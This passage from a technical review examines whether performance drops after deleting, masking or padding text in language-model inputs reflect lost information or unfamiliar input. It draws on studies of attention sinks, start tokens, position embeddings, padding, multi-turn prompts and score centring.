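Training on random deletions does not guarantee that a model is used to the particular deletions an explanation method selects. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations in the last round of training, but this took a lot of computation, and the resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of models trained only on clean inputs. Using real explanations throughout training could increase the computation up to a thousandfold.

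Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also trained on random deletions, but tested whether selected deletions were in-distribution for the model. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch clean and masks random tokens in the other half, at a rate drawn separately for each example between 0% and 100%. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on clean text, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to learn two datasets of artificial stories.

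Their simplest check is to mask the whole text. The model can then use only the text's length, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Missing information cannot explain this, because guessing the most common label requires no information about the text. Models with masked fine-tuning did at least as well as that baseline.

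Partly masked inputs have no such baseline, so the researchers used a statistical test called MaSF. It records the typical range of values inside the network when the model processes randomly masked validation examples. It then calculates how improbable the values from test examples are compared with that range, when an importance method has chosen which words to mask. If the combined probability is below 5%, the test rejects the inputs as out-of-distribution. Only models fine-tuned on masked inputs passed consistently.

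Passing the test does not prove that an input is familiar, and the test can also raise false alarms. It rejected fully masked examples from one set of stories, even though the model's accuracy on them was fine. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar think this happened because the validation data contained very few such examples. They therefore interpret the test's results alongside the model's accuracy.

With a model trained on both clean and altered inputs, researchers can mask words in rounds and recalculate the importance scores each time, without the retraining that the 2021 version of this procedure required. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes a similar remedy for time-series classifiers, which is to add altered examples to the training data.

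### Models that generate text

BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained with mask tokens, but most models that generate text were not. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless adapted GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, to inputs with missing words. This took 15 hours on one graphics processor. They wanted to find the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word. For example, to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

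The unadapted model handled incomplete contexts badly. When it could see only the word "the", anywhere but at the start of the text, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. The researchers fine-tuned it on full contexts half the time and on random subsets the other half. For each subset, they randomly drew the size first and then the tokens. If they had made every subset equally likely, 99% of the subsets of a 1,024-token text would have had between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never have seen a short one.

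Fine-tuning removed the repeated "the" and shortened the explanations. In a set of template sentences, the model needed an average of 13.1 tokens to reach its original prediction before fine-tuning and 7.1 afterwards. Some of the extra tokens had presumably made the input look normal, though fine-tuning may also have changed which words the model used. Perplexity on full contexts improved from 18.3 to 17.1, but Vafa and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the fine-tuning and test data. They would have needed a second model, fine-tuned only on full contexts, to tell whether the altered contexts did any harm.

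A model's performance on full contexts is a poor guide to its performance on incomplete ones, as tests with an artificial language show. Each text in the language has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. If a model is given only three of the 17 digits, and all three are 1s, it should assign a 79% probability to the final digit being 1. Models trained with and without incomplete contexts had the same perplexity on full texts, but the predictions of those trained only on full contexts did not reflect this uncertainty.

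Few researchers seem to have adopted the method for generative models. A common way to find out which tokens influenced a model's output is still to remove earlier tokens and measure the effect, according to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). *DMDIntel* (2026) reports a test of this kind that replaces influential tokens with whitespace. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such tests unreliable for large language models, partly because unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as refusing to answer.

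Diffusion language models come closer to counterfactual training, because they learn to write by filling in masked tokens. Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs, trained on more than a trillion tokens of text with anywhere from none to all of each block masked. Its mask token therefore has a learned meaning, roughly "no information here", which ordinary language models lack. To score an input token, the researchers gradually change the numbers representing it from those of the mask to those of the real word, and add up the effects on the output. Only the two ends of this path occur in training, because the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, though the researchers describe the whole path as familiar to the model.

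A model trained with random masking can still encounter a pattern of masks that it rarely saw in training. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) measure the effect of a prompt by masking all of it and leaving the generated words visible. Random masking rarely produces this pattern. For a 20-token prompt and a five-token answer, with a masking rate drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, it would occur about once in 1.4 million examples.

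Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) show in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that the number of masks also affects accuracy. They gave diffusion models a prompt with 50 worked examples, 10 of which illustrated the rule needed for the final question. After the prompt they placed one mask for the answer and varying numbers of extra masks. The extra masks removed nothing from the prompt, but LLaDA-8B, a model trained from scratch on masked text, became steadily less accurate as more were added. Dream-7B, which started from an ordinary language model, lost 6 to 8 points of accuracy with about 20 extra masks.

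One possible reason is that the input is unfamiliar, since random masking seldom produces a long intact prompt followed by a solid block of masks. However, a version of LLaDA fine-tuned to follow instructions showed a similar decline, and Piskorz and colleagues note that this arrangement is not unusual for that version. They greatly reduced the problem with further fine-tuning that trained the model to give the same predictions however many masks followed the prompt.

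## Alterations that remove no information

Piskorz and colleagues found that placing extra masks after a prompt made diffusion models less accurate, even though the masks removed nothing from the prompt. Such a result rules out, without any retraining, missing information as the cause of the drop, because every fact the model needs is still in place.

Unfamiliar input is then one possible cause, along with distraction and difficulty. The alteration may have added something misleading, such as an irrelevant paragraph containing plausible wrong answers. It may also have made the text harder to process, so that a model of limited capacity would do worse on it however much it was trained on such text. The formal split would count that difficulty as lost information, as with encrypted messages, even though the alteration removed no facts.

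The result also applies only to the alteration tested. Suppose meaningless padding lowers a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and deleting all the nouns lowers it by 15. The 5-point difference does not measure lost information, because padding and missing nouns may disturb the model in different ways. Deleting the nouns might have lowered accuracy by 15 points even in a model trained on text without nouns.

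### Attention sinks

The clearest case involves the first few tokens of a text. A transformer gets information from earlier tokens through attention. A large model has thousands of attention heads, and each head gives every token it can read a score, x. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / [exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)]

The head then adds up information from all n tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must still assign weight when no earlier token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models put much of this unneeded weight on the first few tokens, whatever those are. They called such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that nearly all later tokens can read the first ones, so training easily turns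 them into a place for spare weight.

A sink is useful because it adds almost nothing to a head's output. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the vector a head takes from the first token in Llama 3 8B is much smaller than those it takes from other tokens. They also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a function that does not force the attention weights to sum to 1. Those models developed no sinks, which supports the softmax explanation.

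An invented example shows why removing a sink is harmful. A head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 1,000 other tokens a score of 0. Since exp(8) is 2,981, the first token gets 2,981/3,981, or 75%, of the weight, and the others share the remaining 25%. If the first token is removed, the others share 100%. Removing the token takes away no needed information, but a head that is normally almost idle now sends a signal four times its usual strength to the rest of the network.

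This happens in practice when a model processes a very long text. To save time, it caches its calculations for earlier tokens, and when the cache is full, the obvious remedy is to discard the oldest. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
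| 4 line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Strictly speaking, discarding four words does remove information, since they might belong to the book's title. But putting line breaks in their place, which restores none of the original words, brings the loss to within 0.04 nats of its level with those words. Discarding the first tokens raised the loss by 6.86 nats, so at least 6.82 nats of that rise were unrelated to the words' meaning.

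In a second check, the researchers emptied the cache at every step and recalculated everything from the latest tokens alone. Perplexity was nearly as low as when they kept the first four tokens, presumably because the first token of each recalculated stretch can serve as the sink. Ordinary truncation, which cuts the text before the model reads it, therefore avoids most of this problem.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Discarding the first tokens raised the perplexity of Falcon-7B from 12.12 to 17.90, and that of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to 3,359.95. Both models have 7 billion parameters and were tested on the same books, so parameter count and test text are not enough to predict the size of the effect.

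### Removing a start token

Many developers put a special start token at the beginning of a text. If this token is always the same, it carries no information about the words that follow, so removing it is a nearly ideal control for separating out-of-distribution effects from lost information.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. Some models had a start token at the beginning of every training sequence and others did not. The table gives the models' losses on new text, in nats.

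| Training | Tested with a start token | Tested without one |
|---|---|---|
| Start token always first | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| No fixed start token | 2.69 | 2.70 |

Removing the start token raised the first model's loss by 4.87 nats, from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token reached 2.70 on the same text without the token. Lost information therefore accounts for 0.01 nats of the increase, and distribution shift for the other 4.86. In theory the lost information should be zero, because a fixed token carries no information about the text. The train-and-test design comes very close to that, and the remaining 0.01 could easily be noise, since the researchers tested only 100 sequences.

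The two models also differed in their attention. In the model that had always seen a start token, 91% of the heads used it as a sink, and when it was missing, almost no head had a sink in first position. The other model used whichever token came first as a sink. Xiao and colleagues found something similar in 160-million-parameter models. Leaving the first tokens out of the cache gave a perplexity of 27.87 in an ordinary model and 1,235 in one trained with a dedicated sink token. With that token in place, the second model's perplexity was 18.01. The harm from the same deletion therefore depended on how each model was trained.

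Barbero and colleagues think that attention sinks protect a model against small changes in its input. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and followed the effect through the layers of Gemma 7B. Without the start token, the change spread much further into the model's representations of the other words. If this is right, a researcher who leaves out the start token by mistake will get exaggerated results for every other alteration.

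Sinks also form beyond the first tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes sinks on punctuation-like separators, words with little meaning and background patches of images. Deleting tokens that seem unimportant can therefore be riskier than it looks, because a model may be using them to hold spare attention weight. The survey also covers newer designs that reduce sinks, for instance by adding a gate that lets a head switch itself off. Removing the first tokens would probably harm these models less.

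### Shifted position numbers

Changing the position numbers of words can also harm a model's performance. GPT-2 and many other transformers of its period learned a separate vector for each position in the context window and added it to the vector for the word there. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) kept the words and their order but increased every position number by the same amount, so that a sentence might start at position 101 instead of 1.

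This alteration removes no usable information. A model that used its vectors for positions 1, 2 and 3 at positions 101, 102 and 103, and so on, would make exactly the same predictions as before. The input is strange because a word at position 101 always had 100 tokens before it in training, and now it has almost none.

In one demonstration, GPT-2 Medium continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" after the researchers renumbered the words to start at about 10. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second prompt also had two extra boundary tokens at the front and "the" is a good next word in that sentence. The larger tests are more convincing because the researchers used the same boundary tokens throughout. They tested whether models could identify the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs, and shifting the numbering sharply reduced accuracy for every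 model except RoBERTa. More than 70% of the sentences had their lowest GPT-2 perplexity without any shift.

Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six tasks, and the larger ones were, if anything, more sensitive to shifts in position numbering. With five worked examples in the prompt, performance on most tasks fell by between 2% and 40%. But some prompts gave better results after a shift, so small effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, the 30-billion-parameter model did best on a paraphrase task when the numbering was 300 too high.

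Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each one at all four. As expected, models did worse when the two shifts differed. They also did worse when trained and tested at the same non-zero shift than when trained and tested at zero. Shifting removes no information, so the gap that remained after training can't be lost information. It is probably due to too little training, since the researchers deliberately chose small datasets so that fine-tuning would change the position vectors as little as possible.

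This problem has become less common. Llama and many other later models calculate attention using the distance between two tokens, which stays the same when 100 is added to every position. Researchers who study GPT-2 still need to remember that deleting a word changes the position of every word after it.

### Irrelevant padding

Adding text can disturb a model without removing any information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the evidence word for word to check that it was still accessible. Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

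That padding consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, which could have distracted the model. The researchers therefore replaced them with spaces, but Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48 percentage points. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could read only the evidence and the question, and the only difference from the short version was the distance between the two.

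| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing a short program | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked padding removes no information, can't distract the model and gives it no more text to process, so lost facts, distraction and an overload of text are all poor explanations of these drops. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding and 19.4 with spaces. The larger drop with masking makes sense if the gap itself is the problem, because in training, two passages 30,000 tokens apart would always have had readable text between them.

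Alternatively, attention might work less well over long distances for reasons that no amount of training would remove. Du and colleagues favour the explanation that the models acquired a bias in training, and point out that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were much less affected by spaces. Training one of the open models on padded problems would test this directly, but they did not do so. Their figures for Claude are hard to use because they are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

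Distance doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and question were adjacent, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. A long run of spaces may itself affect the model. Gu and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models lose their attention sink when one repeated token fills the whole input, because all the copies behave like a first token and share the attention weight. Spaces at the start of a prompt could have a milder form of this effect, at least if no start token comes before them.

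Du and colleagues had Mistral copy the relevant evidence from a long prompt, then solve the problem from the copy alone. When the prompt was padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. This is the best evidence that the padded prompts still contained usable facts. Mistral could find the facts and use them, but did much worse when it had to do both in one pass.

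The average accuracy of more recent models appears to hold up better. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters) before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. But accuracy on individual questions rose and fell by large amounts, and these changes largely cancelled out in the averages. For example, if one question goes from 90% correct to 40% and another from 40% to 90%, their average stays at 65%.

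To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had each model answer every question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it. They define instability as

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

where N is the number of questions and Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question i. Random variation alone makes this figure positive, since two sets of 20 answers rarely match exactly. The researchers estimated that part by drawing both sets from the unpadded answers, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they measured 6.7 points, of which chance explained 2.1, leaving 4.6. Among the tenth of questions that suffered most, accuracy fell by an average of 26.2 points after a similar correction.

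Adding as few as ten tokens of pseudo-words changed some answers. Pseudo-words contain no facts and leave the question intact, so lost information can't explain the changes. The same study also tested random web pages and earlier questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers to them. The earlier questions and answers produced the most instability, even though a conversation of that kind is a normal input for a chatbot. Unfamiliar input is therefore a plausible cause but can't be the only one. The earlier questions may distract the model because they resemble the one it has to answer.

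The affected questions were also hard to predict. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model did not correlate with those in another, although each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. The effects of one amount of padding also poorly predicted the effects of another. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.59 between 10 and 100 tokens, but only 0.08 between 10 and 10,000. Questions on which a model was already unsure changed somewhat more, in either direction.

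Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the instability. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Training also affects instability and can increase it. Qwen3.5-9B was more unstable than its base model, with 6.3 points against 3.7 on an older version of the benchmark.

A researcher who deletes a passage and checks whether one answer changes could repeat the test with several alterations that remove no information. The repeats would show how easily the answer changes, but not how much of the deletion's effect came from the altered context being unfamiliar to the model.

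### The same instructions in pieces

Rewriting a prompt is a riskier control because a detail can easily get lost. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tests what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit, includes a check for this. One of its problems asks how long a boy needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers split this problem into five short statements, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn.

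The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Performance averaged 39% lower when the models received an instruction as short statements spread over a conversation than when they received the original instruction. To check whether the short statements had left something out, the researchers also gave the models all the statements at once, as a list in a single message. Performance with the list averaged 95.1% of the original level, so missing content and awkward wording together explain only a small part of the drop.

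The check is informative because the models did well with the list. If they had failed, the researchers could not have told whether the cause was lost content or unfamiliar wording. The 4.9% of performance that the models did lose is ambiguous for the same reason, but comparing models helps. On database queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 93.9% with the original instruction to 81.5% with the list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96.3% to 95.5%. The lists must therefore have contained nearly everything needed, and Claude's drop came mostly from something other than lost content. Laban and colleagues suggest that small models are more affected by rewording, and three small models did keep only 86% to 92% of their performance, but the much larger Llama 4 Scout also kept only 91%.

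An average can hide changes here as well. DeepSeek-R1's average score with the list was 103.6% of its original level, even though it did slightly worse on four of the six tasks after the rewording. One large gain, in describing tables, outweighed the losses.

Lost content has been ruled out, so the 39% drop must come from the conversation itself. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers added a final turn that repeated all the statements and let the model answer once more. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

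| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All statements in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One statement per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One per turn, then all repeated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message again contains all the facts, but GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower than it did with the list alone. The earlier turns must have caused that difference. Conversations are familiar to a chatbot, although ones that reveal a task in fragments may be less common in its training data. The more likely cause is distraction by the model's own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a complete solution too early and then relied on it even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it.

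## Correcting for shifted answers in models that cannot be retrained

Few researchers can afford to retrain a very large model on altered text, and a company that offers a model only through its own servers may not allow retraining. But researchers can often get the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, and use these probabilities to correct for one common effect of unfamiliar input, a shift towards a single answer.

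### The drift towards one answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on sentence pairs from MNLI, RTE and ANLI after deleting words of one class or shuffling the words. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and used four hosted models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). They asked each model for a one-word answer such as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". For the open models, they took the answer word with the highest probability as the model's answer.

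When the text had no nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI pairs, 97% of the pairs in the first round of ANLI and 99% of the RTE pairs. On clean text, it gave its most common answer to 56% to 64% of pairs. DeepSeek's most common answer on MNLI rose from 52% of pairs to 87%. A model that always gives the same answer is right on about a third of MNLI pairs, as if it had no information. But its probabilities may still vary from pair to pair in a way that helps identify the right answer.

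### Subtracting the average score

Language models also favour certain answers when the text is intact. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 tends to repeat answers that appear often in the prompt or near its end, and prefers words that were common in its training data. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, it labelled too many as positive. Raising the probability threshold for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

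To estimate a model's preference for particular answers, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be judged with "N/A". GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% in one case. Dummy text works less well for sentence pairs. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out that when both sentences read "N/A", a model may label one as following from the other because they are identical. Zhou, Wan and colleagues instead estimate the preference by averaging the model's scores over a batch of real inputs.

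Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the same idea to calculate centred accuracy. They score each answer by the logarithm of its probability. For each alteration separately, they subtract an answer's average score over all items from its score on each item. The prediction for each item is the answer with the highest remaining score. In this invented example, a model answers four yes-or-no questions about altered text.

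| Correct answer | Probability of "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Centred "yes" | Centred "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | 0.20 | −1.14 |
| Yes | 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| No | 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| No | 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.25 | 0.94 |

The model answers "yes" every time, so its raw accuracy is 50%. The average scores are −0.26 for "yes" and −1.85 for "no". After subtracting each answer's average from its scores, "no" scores higher on the last two questions and accuracy rises to 100%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, but it needs a whole batch of items and works best when the correct answers are about equally common. If all four correct answers had been "yes", the subtraction would have lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%.

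AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. With two possible answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" item. Guessing gives 50%. In the example, AUC is 100% because both "yes" items score above both "no" items.

The share retained makes results comparable between models and tasks with different clean scores:

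share retained = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Qwen's centred accuracy on MNLI was 88.9% on clean text and 68.5% without nouns. With chance at 33.3%, it retained 35.2/55.6, or 63%.

### How much the correction changes

| Model and task | Raw drop without nouns | Centred drop | Most common answer, clean | Most common answer, no nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, MNLI | 25.9 | 20.4 | 35% | 57% |
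| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 35.7 | 25.3 | 51% | 90% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, MNLI | 31.9 | 25.7 | 63% | 96% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTE | 32.5 | 25.6 | 64% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 32B, MNLI | 19.5 | 17.5 | 38% | 44% |
| OLMo 3 32B, RTE | 29.2 | 28.9 | 60% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, MNLI | 28.2 | 20.9 | 38% | 65% |

Centring removed about a quarter of GPT-4o's apparent drop on MNLI. That part of the drop can't have been caused by lost information, because the model received no extra text. Centring mattered more for DeepSeek, whose share retained on MNLI was 22% by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. It made little difference to the OLMo models, whose answers had shifted less.

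Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no answer probabilities, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could report only raw accuracy for them. Mistral retained 36% on MNLI without nouns, the lowest of the eight models. DeepSeek's figure would have been even lower without centring, so Mistral's may be due more to a drift towards one answer than to the missing nouns.

### Disruption that centring misses

Subtracting an average removes only a preference that is the same for every item. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the error in a model's scores into a label-marginal shift, which is a constant preference for some answers, and a class-conditional shift, which depends on the text being judged. In its example, a model is right only 30% of the time on a task with two answers because it mostly ranks the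 items the wrong way round. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to 50% at best. Reversing its scores as well raises accuracy to 80%, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled examples.

Missing nouns might also lead a model to misread some sentences and not others. Subtracting a single value cannot correct errors that vary between sentences, so they stay in the centred drop, where they look like lost information. GPT-4o's remaining 20.9-point drop may therefore still include some out-of-distribution effects.

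Centred scores can be useless even when the text is complete. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave models with 8 or 9 billion parameters a few labelled sentences and then an intact sentence to classify. They varied the label words, using pairs such as "circle" and "square" as well as "positive" and "negative". In 45 of the 86 cases they analysed with eight labelled sentences, the model chose almost the same label whatever the sentence was. Subtracting the average score balanced the answers in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the centred scores contained no information about the sentence. A centred accuracy near chance therefore does not prove that an alteration destroyed the information in a text.

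### Altered examples in the prompt

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to imitate retraining by putting altered examples with their correct answers in the prompts of the two OLMo models. They put five examples, either unaltered or without nouns, before each test item and measured how much performance the models retained on test items without nouns.

| Model and task | No examples | Five clean examples | Five examples without nouns |
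|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, MNLI | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| OLMo 3 32B, ANLI round 1 | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 32B, QNLI | 44% | 56% | 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B, MNLI | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| OLMo 3 7B, ANLI round 2 | 3% | 18% | 12% |

QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Examples helped on some tasks, but altered examples were not consistently better than clean ones, and the two never differed by more than six points. The gain seems to come from demonstrating the task rather than from adapting the model to missing nouns.

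Despite this result, the shift may still have lowered the models' scores. Fine-tuning on altered text raised RoBERTa's scores, but it used a whole training set and changed the model's weights. Five examples may be too few to teach a model what it can still infer from a sentence without its nouns.

### Cues that survive the alteration

Conversely, a small drop does not prove that an alteration removed little of what the task requires. When nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. On MNLI, the smaller OLMo model retained 68% and the larger one 70%. Grok, which reasons before it answers, showed a much smaller gap between the tasks, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but its figures come from raw accuracy on only 400 items per task.

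MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it, or they might be using cues in its hypotheses, such as "not". To compare these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the MNLI pairs into easy ones, which their word-counting classifier labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones. Without nouns, the larger OLMo model lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", it lost more on easy pairs. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same reversal. The hosted models did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones without nouns.

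The researchers then built 368 new pairs that no model could have memorised. The first sentence of each pair came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For 316 pairs, two language models that were not being tested wrote the second sentence, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. The other 52 paired sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. The table gives the share retained for five of the models.

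| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |

When nouns were missing, all eight models lost less performance on the MNLI-style pairs, and memorisation cannot explain this difference. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, all seven models they tested lost more on these pairs. Within the MNLI-style set, easy pairs also lost 11 to 28 points less than hard ones when the nouns were missing, so the result doesn't depend only on comparing two styles of writing.

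The "cue-free" pairs may still contain cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on a partial recreation of SNLI by three language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked their pairs with a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. But they had trained it on MNLI, so it could detect only cues that MNLI shares. Most of the pairs also had just one human label, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. These limitations leave the size of the difference less certain than its direction.

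Multiple-choice tests have similar weaknesses. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science problems, when given only the answer options. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Deleting the question removes what a person would need, but the model can still use the wording of the options.

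### Answers the model already knows

A model may also do well on damaged text because it can answer without the text. BioASQ is a collection of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took its 1,519 yes-or-no questions and altered only the passages. They used AUC because most of the models answered "yes" more often as the evidence got worse.

Five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC when given no passage. The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain this, since a classifier trained on the wording scored 64.5% on newer questions, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The models most likely answered using biomedical facts they learned in training.

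Altering the passages therefore looks almost harmless when scores are measured from chance. With only nouns and verbs left, the five models retained 83% to 96% of their above-chance score. When scores are measured from the no-passage score instead, four of the models kept only 51% to 73% of the passages' contribution. Like ablated information, this percentage is unreliable when the text adds little. GPT-4o's AUC was only five points higher with the passages than without them, and its estimate of 23% has a 95% interval from −14% to 50%.

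### Answers that fit neither expectation

Taking the most probable of a few permitted words as the model's answer can hide a breakdown, because the model might have written something else if unrestricted. In experiments with two expected answers, researchers can check for this by letting the model write freely and counting the answers that match neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. They sorted the models' answers into the original, the substitute and "other", using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. They also tried harmless substitutions, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15% of the answers still fell under "other". Strict matching accounts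 for some of these, since 40% of a sample of 40 were variants of the original answer that it had missed.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) sorts answers into four categories, adding one for answers that mention both possibilities, and counts every output in the total. Discarding answers that fit neither possibility would make a disrupted model look as if it had chosen between the two.

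The check matters most when a researcher measures only the balance between two answers. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that process both images and text false statements about famous people, buildings and artworks. They measured

margin = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the context)

and then disabled parts of the network to see how the margin changed. Suppose the remembered answer falls from 60% to 6% and the contextual one from 30% to 6%. The margin drops from 0.69 to 0, as if the model now trusted the context more, but both answers have become less likely and something else has taken their place.

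Paraselli and colleagues therefore had another language model label each written answer as remembered, contextual or neither. When they blocked attention to the context, the share of answers labeled "neither" stayed below 10% in all three models. When they switched off groups of layers, this share was mostly low but rose in Ministral, so they repeated that analysis without the "neither" answers and found the same trend. In a third experiment, they copied activations from later layers into the first layer. Ministral's "neither" rate began to climb when the copied activations came from about layer 30, which suggests that the model could not properly process activations from its last layers in that position.

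They altered the network rather than the text, but the same count works for deleted or shuffled words. It detects disruption only when the model gives an answer outside the permitted ones. Muse Glimmer would pass easily on sentence pairs without nouns, because it gave nearly all of them the same permitted answer.

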